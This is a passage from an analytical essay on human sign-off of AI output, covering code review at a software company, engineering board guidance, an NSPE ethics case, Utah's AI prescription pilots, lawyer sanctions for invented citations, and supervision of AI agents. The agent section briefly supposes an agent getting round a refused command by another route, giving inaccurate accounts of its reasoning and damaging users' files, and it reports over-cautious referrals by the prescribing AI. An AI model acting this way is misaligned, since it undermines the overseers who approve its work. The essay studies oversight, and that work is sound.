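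The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the 89 percent in the table also applies to early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the work carefully or at all, and Medicare rejected a bare countersignature on a resident's note for much the same reason. But the pattern is consistent with reviewers who had a fixed amount of time for careful work and handled the rest more quickly.

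He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, often because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is fairly good evidence that AI did not cause a surge in changes that failed immediately.

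The stable revert rate is much weaker evidence about defects that take longer to appear. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may go unnoticed for longer. A security hole can sit in working software for years. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. The rate may have stayed stable because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the human reviews had never caught many serious faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss later defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

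The merge rate has a similar weakness. Reviewers who approve more readily also merge more, so even a stable rate would not show that quality had held up. He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat, but the share of proposed changes that developers did not merge rose from 9 to 15 percent.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than a general neglect of AI-written code. The paper also found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code over time.

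In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, estimates of how often changes go unreviewed depend on the method of counting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. A few large projects with many unreviewed changes can dominate a total without affecting the typical project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by all five agents it examined merged faster on average than changes by people, but changes by four of the five drew more comments. Faster approval therefore does not necessarily mean less attention, particularly if agents get simpler tasks.

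At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Review declined for all changes, seemingly because of the volume of work. Some open-source projects appear to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. A team that relies on automated checks in place of human reviewers needs those tests to be right.

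## How licensing bodies and courts have treated AI output so far

A software company can decide for itself whether a person must approve AI-written code, but engineers, doctors and lawyers have less choice because a board or a court can penalise them for what they sign. Engineering boards have mostly told their licensees that existing duties still apply. Utah has waived some of its prescribing laws so that AI systems can renew prescriptions. Judges have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented.

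### Guidance from engineering boards

Under the position statement NCEES adopted in 2025, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and may not use AI to practise outside their competence. They must check AI output independently before anyone implements it. The documentation should make clear the methods, data sources and assumptions behind a result. The statement has no legal force of its own, and NCEES urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules.

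The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees on 23 January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board noted that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. It had seen a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and it expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

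North Carolina's board approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on 16 July 2025. Under the guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data that goes into the tool, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should also review the work in progress and the final product, and keep records of inputs, outputs and validation.

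The guidelines are based on the state's binding rule on responsible charge, which requires knowledge, control and the ability to answer questions. The duty to be able to reproduce the output appears only in the guidelines. To punish an engineer who could not reproduce the output, the board would probably have to argue that the engineer lacked the knowledge and control that the rule requires.

It is also unclear how much of the work the engineer must be able to reproduce. An engineer can recalculate the load on a beam by hand. If an AI tool compares ten thousand layouts and recommends one, the engineer can't repeat the search by hand but can calculate whether the recommended layout meets the code. Running the same prompt again would prove little, because a language model can give a different answer each time.

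The reproduction test would probably catch an engineer who uses AI to work in an unfamiliar field, even one who could answer questions about the output after reading it carefully. It is less useful for catching an engineer who could redo the calculation but doesn't. For example, Duncan, who approved the rod change at the Hyatt Regency, presumably knew how to calculate the load on the connection.

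### Evidence that depends on the tool

PEGNL licenses engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Its board approved the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026. Members who do not follow the guideline could face discipline, and the committee that handles complaints will consider the evidence those members kept.

That evidence depends on the type of tool. An engineer who uses a custom or in-house model must be able to show where the data came from, how someone checked the data and the outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data, so an engineer who uses a commercial AI assistant cannot show where it came from. Instead, the engineer must show four things:

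- The provider is reputable and has published its commitments on responsible AI, along with the tool's limitations and known biases.
- The tool suits the task, and the engineer considered its limitations.
- If the tool retrieves information from particular sources, the engineer documented those sources and assessed their quality.
- A professional reviewed and independently verified the output more thoroughly, to make up for what nobody outside the developer can inspect.

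The last requirement is the most important, since a provider's good reputation is weak evidence that a particular calculation is right. Members must also take reasonable steps to verify a tool, such as testing it on problems with known answers and checking how its results change with the inputs.

In PEGNL's example of permitted use, an engineer makes a structural design manually, uses AI to optimise it, and then manually checks the result against the codes. Engineers may not rely solely on AI for a seismic analysis or submit unverified AI drawings as final. Members cannot blame software in a disciplinary hearing, and they must disclose AI use when it materially influences a deliverable.

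| Body | Date | Legal force | Main demand on the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES | 2025 | None unless a state adopts it | Independent checks before implementation |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | July 2025 | Guidelines that apply a binding rule | Ability to reproduce the output without AI |
| Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors | January 2026 | None; the board shared the NCEES statement for awareness | As in the NCEES statement |
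| PEGNL | May 2026 | Guideline; departures could lead to discipline | Evidence that fits the type of tool, and disclosure |

### What the boards have left open

In July 2025, NCSEA, which represents structural engineers' associations, told engineers that no regulation dealt specifically with their use of AI. It compared an AI error to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer. In August 2026, the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association for engineering firms, published *Leading Through AI Risk*. The report drew on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Every group held that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The institute cautioned that such a small, hand-picked group cannot measure opinion across the profession.

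That agreement establishes who is responsible for the work but not what the engineer must do before sealing it. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), writing as executive director of Florida's engineering board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Florida requires engineers to approve decisions that could affect the public before those decisions are implemented. A junior engineer who wants to change a connection can ask first, but an AI tool may settle hundreds of such details in one run without presenting any of them as a decision.

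NCEES's member boards considered changes to the model texts at their annual meeting in August 2026. According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), one proposal would define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". The licensing committee proposed the definition because of sealing fraud, including online brokers who sell work with fake seals. None of the motion titles on the agenda mentions AI, though most give only a rule number. If states adopted the definition, an engineer who sealed an AI-produced design would be expressly asserting control over the document.

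### One engineer, two AI drafts

The ethics panel of the National Society of Professional Engineers has examined AI use in the most detail, in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns an environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a newly recognised contaminant, and plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from that site. The engineer was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired.

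The engineer gave the client's information to AI software, refined the prompts a few times, and received a draft report. The engineer checked key facts against journal articles, searched the web to make sure the wording was not copied, and made small changes. The engineer then sealed the report and sent it to the client marked as a draft.

The engineer prepared the plans with a new AI drafting tool they had never used before, reviewed the output only cursorily, and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

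The panel drew on two earlier cases about software. One of them, Case 90-6, let engineers seal drawings made with computer-aided design. It already named AI as the next step, and warned that engineers might use design software as "a crutch or substitute for judgement".

In case 98-3, an engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to let him design any construction project, even a highway, by pointing and clicking. He bought it and began offering facilities design and construction services, in which he had no experience. The panel found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgment. In case 24-2, the panel faulted an engineer who was competent but had relied on an AI tool's plans without proper oversight.

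The panel reached three conclusions:

- **The report:** using AI was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had not included the necessary technical citations.
- **The plans:** using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing its output without maintaining responsible charge was.
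- **Disclosure:** the engineer had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it, but should consider doing so when AI plays a significant part.

The panel's reasoning on disclosure is less settled than its conclusion. In its discussion, the panel wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the rule that engineers give credit for others' work. An engineer in Newfoundland and Labrador who used AI in the same way would have had to tell the client.

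NSPE's panel found that the engineer had violated licensing law, but it cannot suspend a licence. Only a state board or a court can enforce that law.

### Is a thorough check enough?

The panel held that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer had reviewed it, checked its facts and adjusted the text, all after the AI had written the draft. Yet in discussing the plans, the panel quoted NSPE's position that a later review alone does not amount to responsible charge.

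In both jobs, the engineer gathered the client's information and gave it to the software, so this early involvement does not explain the different results. The difference was that the engineer checked the report carefully but gave the plans only a cursory check. If that decided the matter, a careful review of the plans might have been enough, contrary to the position the panel quoted.

The type of content is a better explanation. The client found the introduction, which covered the contaminant's manufacture, use and characteristics, exceptionally polished, but thought the section on the groundwater data needed editing. The report read as if two people had written it, which suggests that the AI's main contribution was the introduction. An engineer can confirm published facts about a chemical one at a time, and few of those facts involve an engineering decision. A set of plans contains many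 such decisions, and a reviewer has to know that a safety feature should be there to notice that it is missing.

On that reading, a later check can be enough for text that reports established facts but not for a design, which makes the two parts of the opinion consistent. But the panel never drew this distinction, and according to its statement of facts, the software produced the initial draft of the whole report.

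The panel also compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only when satisfied that they meet professional standards. An engineer who does this takes part in developing the design, so the AI's output is an intermediate step in the engineer's own work, which is consistent with the position on responsible charge. But this holds only if the engineer is prepared to reopen the design decisions. An engineer who only reads a finished design carefully has not taken part in developing it, even if they call it an intern's draft.

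The panel has not yet heard a case in which an engineer thoroughly checked an AI design but did not help develop it. The panel criticised the lack of a "comprehensive verification process", which suggests that verification might have been enough, but the position it quoted suggests otherwise. Until the panel or a board settles this, it is safer for engineers to set the constraints in writing before running the tool and to record which of its choices they questioned and changed.

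### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Medical regulators have gone further than engineering boards in one respect. Under a January 2026 agreement with the company Doctronic, Utah plans to let an AI system renew prescriptions before a doctor has seen its decision. A 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific legal requirements for a limited trial. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

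The system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It has to ask about side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and pass complicated cases to a physician. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
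2. A physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it.
3. The system renews prescriptions semi-autonomously, and clinicians review a random sample.

Published accounts disagree about when the phases change. Healthesystems reports that physicians review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and later about 10 percent of prescriptions. With ten drug classes, Dinsmore's version would require 2,500 advance reviews.

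The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company can pay damages, but it has no medical licence to lose. Doctronic must report each month how often physicians agreed with the system. The agreement runs for twelve months, and either party can end it at any time.

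### A dispute about who should review the renewals

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on poor treatment for months or years.

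The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that the trial already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. That answer covers only the first phase. The board's objection to refills without a physician's judgment applies much more strongly to the later phases, when patients may get the drug before any physician has looked at the case.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports the pilot's first results. The AI system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the remaining 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

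Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing 720, and physicians would hesitate over about 65 of those. Physicians can hold back those 65 in the first phase, but in the second the prescriptions would go out before any physician reviewed them. If physicians later read a random tenth of the renewals, they would see six or seven of the 65. The system may improve before the second phase, and most of the 65 may be harmless. In the early reports, Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as none, minor, or minor to moderate, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

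The agreement rate is also a flawed measure of safety because the physicians saw the system's recommendation before deciding, and doctors in experiments have often accepted wrong advice from AI. A better test would have some physicians decide on the same requests without seeing the recommendation.

After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported that physicians still had to approve every renewal.

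### A clinician's name on a prescription nobody wrote

Utah announced three more trials on 5 October 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, Expect Fitness will draft physiotherapy plans, and Nolla Health will prescribe treatments for mild to moderate acne. The state agreed not to enforce parts of its medical and pharmacy laws against the companies.

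Nolla's system can start new treatment, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. The system will issue prescriptions to the next 400 patients on its own, and a physician will review them weekly. After that, the physician will review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent.

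Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. After the first 100 patients, the name will no longer mean that a clinician reviewed the prescription before the pharmacy received it. An engineer's seal used this way would be plan stamping. Utah has approved the arrangement and published how much review takes place, so regulators are not misled, but a pharmacist or patient who sees only the name might be.

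Acne creams carry less risk than many drugs, since their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The medical board also had more say this time. Nolla met with it before the trial began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. After the dispute over Doctronic, Utah dropped two drugs from that company's list.

### Signing notes that AI drafted

Some doctors sign visit notes that AI software has drafted from a recording of the conversation. The federal hospital rules on authentication apply to an entry no matter who or what typed it, so whoever signs an AI-drafted note confirms that it is accurate. The Federation of State Medical Boards published guidance on AI in clinical practice in April 2024, but the federation does not license or discipline physicians.

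AI drafting could make the Medicare rule on teaching physicians harder to enforce. Auditors can recognise a stored statement that the physician was present because it reads the same in every chart. An AI tool could word the statement differently for each patient, so a false one would look more like something the physician had written about that visit.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have the largest enforcement record on AI output, and it began with a duty that predates the technology. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer must check the filing adequately but need not have written or directed it, so a partner may sign a brief that a junior colleague wrote. People who represent themselves have the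 same duty.

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with names and citations, an error known as hallucination. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving such errors, lists ten fabricated cases in that matter. In June 2023, a federal court in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to judges.

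Some courts have since made the duty explicit. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to a state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they look up real documents before answering.

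Paying for a specialised tool does not replace reading the cases. In late April 2026, courts fined lawyers whose errors Charlotin attributes to CoCounsel and LexisNexis products, all sold for legal work.

### How many cases, and what lawyers paid

Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. His database listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. By 10 October, it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions that involved a lawyer:

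| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to about 10 October | 361 |

Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's early May list, which cover 22 April to 6 May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves, and the list shows no fine for any of them. Courts mostly warned them. Eighteen entries, all American, named a lawyer as the party who had used AI:

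| Outcome for the lawyer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Listed payment of $1,000 to $2,500 | 6 |
| Listed payment of $7,000 to $17,200 | 3 |
| Filing struck in whole or part, with no payment | 2 |
| Warning or admonishment only | 4 |
| Order to explain, with no penalty yet | 3 |

The median payment among the nine lawyers with a listed amount was $2,500, or a little over eight hours of work at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. Some courts also required training or referred the lawyer to the bar, which can discipline them separately. Two weeks of decisions are a small sample, but the typical penalty in them was much smaller than the ones that make the news.

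The largest penalties often include the other side's costs. ComplexDiscovery reports that American courts imposed about $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, including $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing law firm that discovered the fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Such awards give opposing lawyers a financial reason to check every citation.

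Officials have also signed decisions that relied on invented cases. In 2025, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, reviewed 114 American cases involving lawyers from a database and found none in which a prosecutor had used AI. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated a trial court's order over invented and misrepresented cases. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

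### Have the sanctions worked?

The number of cases has kept rising. The 361 decisions in just over nine months of 2026 amount to a yearly pace of about 465, more than twice the 2025 total. Pamela Langham (2026) wrote for Maryland's bar association that invented citations had gone from a shocking anomaly to a recurring systemic problem.

Sanctions may be having an effect even though the number of cases is rising. Far more lawyers may be using AI than in 2024, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. If AI-assisted filings had tripled while cases doubled, lawyers would be checking better than before. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the rate is unknown. Comparing courts that fine heavily with courts that only warn would help, but judges probably save the largest fines for the worst conduct, which would distort the comparison.

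The penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to change habits. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Bloomberg that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. Lawyers short of time may take the chance that a citation is real. Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, rejected that excuse, telling AFP, "Just do your job and read the cases."

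An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can search for it in a minute or two. A missing safety feature in a set of plans takes much longer to find. Hundreds of lawyers did not check for invented cases, even though they had a clear duty to do so, each filing had a named signer, and a judge could punish them within weeks.

The database may soon become a less reliable measure. It depends largely on Charlotin, who told Bloomberg that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". If he stopped adding cases, the count would stop rising even if lawyers kept filing invented citations.

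## Whether these rules could govern sign-off on AI agents

The duties that engineering boards now apply to AI output were written with drafters and junior staff in mind, but an agent can make hundreds of choices between one message and the next. Whether a signer can meet each duty depends partly on the signer, and partly on how much work the organisation expects one person to approve and how it has set up the agent.

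### The duties one by one

The requirement to be competent in the subject carries over unchanged, since a structural engineer who can judge a drafter's steel connection can judge an agent's. Florida also requires engineers to know their staff's technical abilities, which is harder with an agent. An engineer who has watched a drafter handle ten difficult connections can guess how the drafter will handle the next one, but an agent may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. The engineer can test the agent on problems with known answers, though the results are a reliable guide only to similar problems.

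Competence can also fade if the signer stops doing the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that people who oversee agents should regularly alternate between doing the task with AI and doing it without. The usual route to an engineering licence includes four years working under a licensed engineer, and a junior who spends them approving an agent's output may never learn to design.

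An engineer can control an agent's decisions before they take effect only if the agent stops and waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists several ways to arrange this. People can review the agent's plan before it runs, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent in the middle of a task, and developers can make the agent flag its uncertainty and any irreversible action. Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents, for example, offers two kinds of check. The user can confirm a proposed action, or the agent can hand control back so that a person can change the settings or add context before the action is taken. Handing back control is closer to what Florida requires, because engineers there must consider the alternatives before approving a decision, and a yes-or-no prompt shows only one option.

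If the agent stopped at every decision, the signer would spend the day answering prompts. An engineer could instead list the decisions that need her approval, such as a change of material or assumed load, and set written limits for the rest. Physicians do something similar when they approve a standing order. Frequent prompts can also fail to produce real review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people gave up reviewing what the agent showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving, not growing trust.

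A company can easily give an engineer the authority to reject an agent's work, and rejection causes little delay because the agent can try again within minutes. But refusing one step may not stop the agent, which may find another way to the same result. If the engineer refuses a command that would overwrite a file of load data, for example, the agent might write a short program that overwrites it anyway. To make her refusal effective, the company has to remove the agent's access to the file.

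Being able to answer a peer's questions is a weaker test when an AI agent did the work. A final drawing rarely records the options its designers rejected, whereas an agent can log every alternative it tried. That log would help a conscientious engineer, but an engineer who ignored the design until the board wrote to him could also ask the agent for a summary and answer from that. North Carolina's guideline that an engineer should be able to reproduce the output without AI is harder to satisfy this way. The agent's account of its reasons may also be inaccurate, so the engineer needs to be able to justify the design without it.

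Record-keeping is the easiest duty to meet, at least for the agent's part, because software can automatically store every input, action and output. But a board also needs to know what the signer did, so the records must include the signer's questions, changes and rejections. Such records could expose careless approval better than paper files do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. However, the length of a review does not show whether the signer was reading.

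Limits on how many people one professional may supervise don't transfer directly to AI agents. Medicare's limit of four residents works because a resident can see only so many patients in an hour, but one agent may produce as much as forty drafters. A useful rule would limit how many items each signer approves in a week or set a minimum review time for each item.

### Two hundred items in a 40-hour week

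Suppose an agent produces 200 items a week, such as designs for steel connections, and 1 percent of them are defective. Over a 50-week year, that is 10,000 items, 100 of them defective. One engineer has 40 hours a week to sign them. She could involve herself closely in each design, spend 12 minutes checking each finished design, or examine a random 5 percent sample.

The comparison rests on these assumptions:

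- Close involvement takes two hours per item, during which the engineer approves the plan, follows the main decisions and checks the result. She catches 90 percent of the defects.
- A 12-minute check catches between 30 and 88 percent of defects. The lower figure is roughly how often doctors fixed the errors in AI-drafted messages, and the upper one is how far human review cut the errors in speech-recognition notes.
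- The sample consists of ten items a week. Each gets a two-hour examination that also catches 90 percent of defects.
- The engineer corrects every defect she catches, and the items she does not examine go out as they are.

| Method | Hours needed each week | Defective items examined in a year | Defective items released in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close involvement in every item | 400 | 100 | 10 |
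| 12-minute check of every item | 40 | 100 | 12 to 70 |
| 5% random sample | 20 | 5 | 95 or 96 |

Close involvement would need ten engineers, or one engineer and an agent running at a tenth of its speed. It could still be worthwhile. If an engineer needs six hours to design a connection without the agent, designing 200 connections a week would take 1,200 hours, and close involvement would save two-thirds of that time.

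The 12-minute check is impractical because it fills the whole week, leaving no time to correct a defect or ask a question. If the engineer wrongly suspects even 5 percent of the sound designs, she has about ten more to investigate each week. The 30 percent figure may also be too high for this job, because errors were much more common in those messages than they are in the agent's designs.

Checking only a sample lets almost every defect through, as did Indiana's weekly review of 5 percent of charts. Sampling is more useful for detecting that the agent has become worse. If the defect rate rose to 10 percent, a weekly sample of ten would have about a 65 percent chance of including a defective item in the first week, and about an 88 percent chance within two weeks.

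The engineer could instead spend the 40 hours on the 20 riskiest items, two hours each, and release the other 180 unread. If those 20 contained half the defects, the engineer would catch 45 defects a year and release the other 55. That is better than checking every item for 12 minutes only if the short check catches fewer than 45 percent of defects. Microsoft has argued for this kind of sorting, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person. But if the agent ranked items by its own uncertainty, its confident mistakes would be released unread.

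### Where the fit is poor

The rules for taking over finished work are mostly written for work that a licensed professional produced, and Florida's requirement to redo the whole design would leave little reason to use an agent. Utah also lets an engineer who prepared only part of a plan seal it after clearly identifying and thoroughly reviewing the part they are responsible for, according to the text on CounselStack. The other states' rules do not spell out this arrangement. An engineer could use it to exclude the agent's part, but then no licensed person would be responsible for that part, even though the building would still depend on it.

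Agents may also act before anyone has reviewed their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so someone who approved running a script was also approving whatever the script contained. Because the study collected reports of harm, it doesn't measure how often agents do damage, but it does show that a prompt doesn't guarantee a review.

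Medicine allows a supervisor to sign after care has been given when a patient cannot wait. The supervisor can still change an antibiotic for the next dose, but someone reviewing an agent's work afterward cannot recover a file it deleted if nobody had copied it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends considering whether an action can be reversed when deciding what an agent may do, so two actions of the same type can need different permission. An agent could then edit a draft freely but would have to stop for permission before sending it to the contractor.

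Graded supervision depends on the learner staying the same person. A residency director who loosens oversight of a second-year resident relies on that resident's first-year record. A company might likewise check all of an agent's work at first and only a sample after a good year. But if the supplier then replaces the model, the good record applies only to the old one.

The company could go back to full review after each replacement, but this would take a lot of time. To be about 95 percent confident that the defect rate is no more than 1 percent, an engineer has to review 300 randomly chosen items and find no defects. At two hours each, that takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks. The confidence level also assumes that she misses nothing. If the supplier replaced the model every four months, she would spend most of the year requalifying it.

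### An intern, a tool, or neither

On one view, existing rules already cover these difficulties because AI is a tool or behaves like an intern. NSPE's ethics panel has drawn both comparisons. One advantage of this view is that boards can discipline careless signers now, without waiting for a legislature to define an AI agent.

The two comparisons lead to different duties, however. An engineer who relies on a calculation program tests it, learns its limits and checks that the results make sense. She does not supervise each step, because the same inputs give the same answer. An intern makes choices, so the engineer has to direct and review the work. An agent that chooses a load path or a connection type is closer to an intern, and the engineer who signs its work should have the same duty to direct and review it.

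Comparing an AI agent to an intern overlooks what makes an intern manageable. A good intern knows when to ask for help, and residency programmes specify when a resident must call a supervisor, but an agent may carry on confidently when it should ask. An intern also works slowly enough for a supervisor to keep up, so the rules on responsible charge never needed to limit the volume of work.

The comparison works better when the agent checks an engineer's work. NSPE's *Licensure* quotes an earlier opinion that let an unregistered engineer check a registered engineer's work as an interim step, as long as the registered engineer made the final decisions. An agent could recalculate an engineer's connections and list possible errors for her to investigate. Because she directed the design, she can easily meet most of the duties. If the agent misses an error, she is no worse off than without the agent,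 unless relying on it has made her less careful.

### Licensing the AI in stages

Some health policy experts would license the AI itself. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argued that the Food and Drug Administration's current approach suits narrow tools but struggles with generative AI, which doctors can use in many areas of medicine. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for well-defined tasks. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go much further and let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The paper suggested that letting AI practice independently might still be going too far.

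*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, describes a proposal to license AI systems in stages modelled on a doctor's career. An AI system would first take the equivalent of national board examinations, then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could switch the system off if it performed badly.

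A new federal digital board would ideally run the licensing scheme, with state medical boards handling discipline. The developer would have to rerun updated tests every year. A board could put an AI system on probation, require a correction or suspend its licence, and would publish any action it took. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the licence was restricted or the function was risky. Developers would become liable as the system gained independence on lower-risk functions.

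That change in liability is the most useful part for sign-off. The engineering boards' guidance holds the signer fully responsible however much of the work the agent does, while the licensing proposal would make the developer liable for errors that a clinician had no realistic opportunity to prevent. The scheme would still need a fair way to decide when a function had become independent, because developers and hospitals would each want the other to be liable.

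The licensing proposal would also have trouble when models are replaced. Developers would get a licence for the base model, according to an article on the website of CHLPI, Harvard Law School's centre for health law. But a hospital's product may combine one company's base model with another company's adjustments and add-ons from a third, so the licensed model might behave differently in use. With a yearly test, clinicians could also spend months using a version that nobody has examined. A stricter rule would suspend the licence, or at least the model's autonomy, whenever the developer made a substantial change.

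Copies of a model share its faults, so suspending the model could protect patients in hundreds of hospitals. It could also take a service away from all those hospitals, which might make a board hesitate. A medical board rarely faces this choice when it suspends one doctor.

Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that another team of physicians and researchers has endorsed licensing, particularly for clinical AI that sets its own goals and carries out tasks without human supervision. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's template, describes the same path as a "proven governance model" that nurse practitioners and physician assistants have followed, though the studies of nurse practitioners are more mixed. The bill would also require a super-majority vote for any rule restricting what AI may do, which it presents as protection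 against doctors guarding their own territory. That concern is reasonable, but the requirement would make it harder to tighten oversight as soon as performance drops, which a supervisor must be able to do under graded supervision.

### Signing for software without a licence

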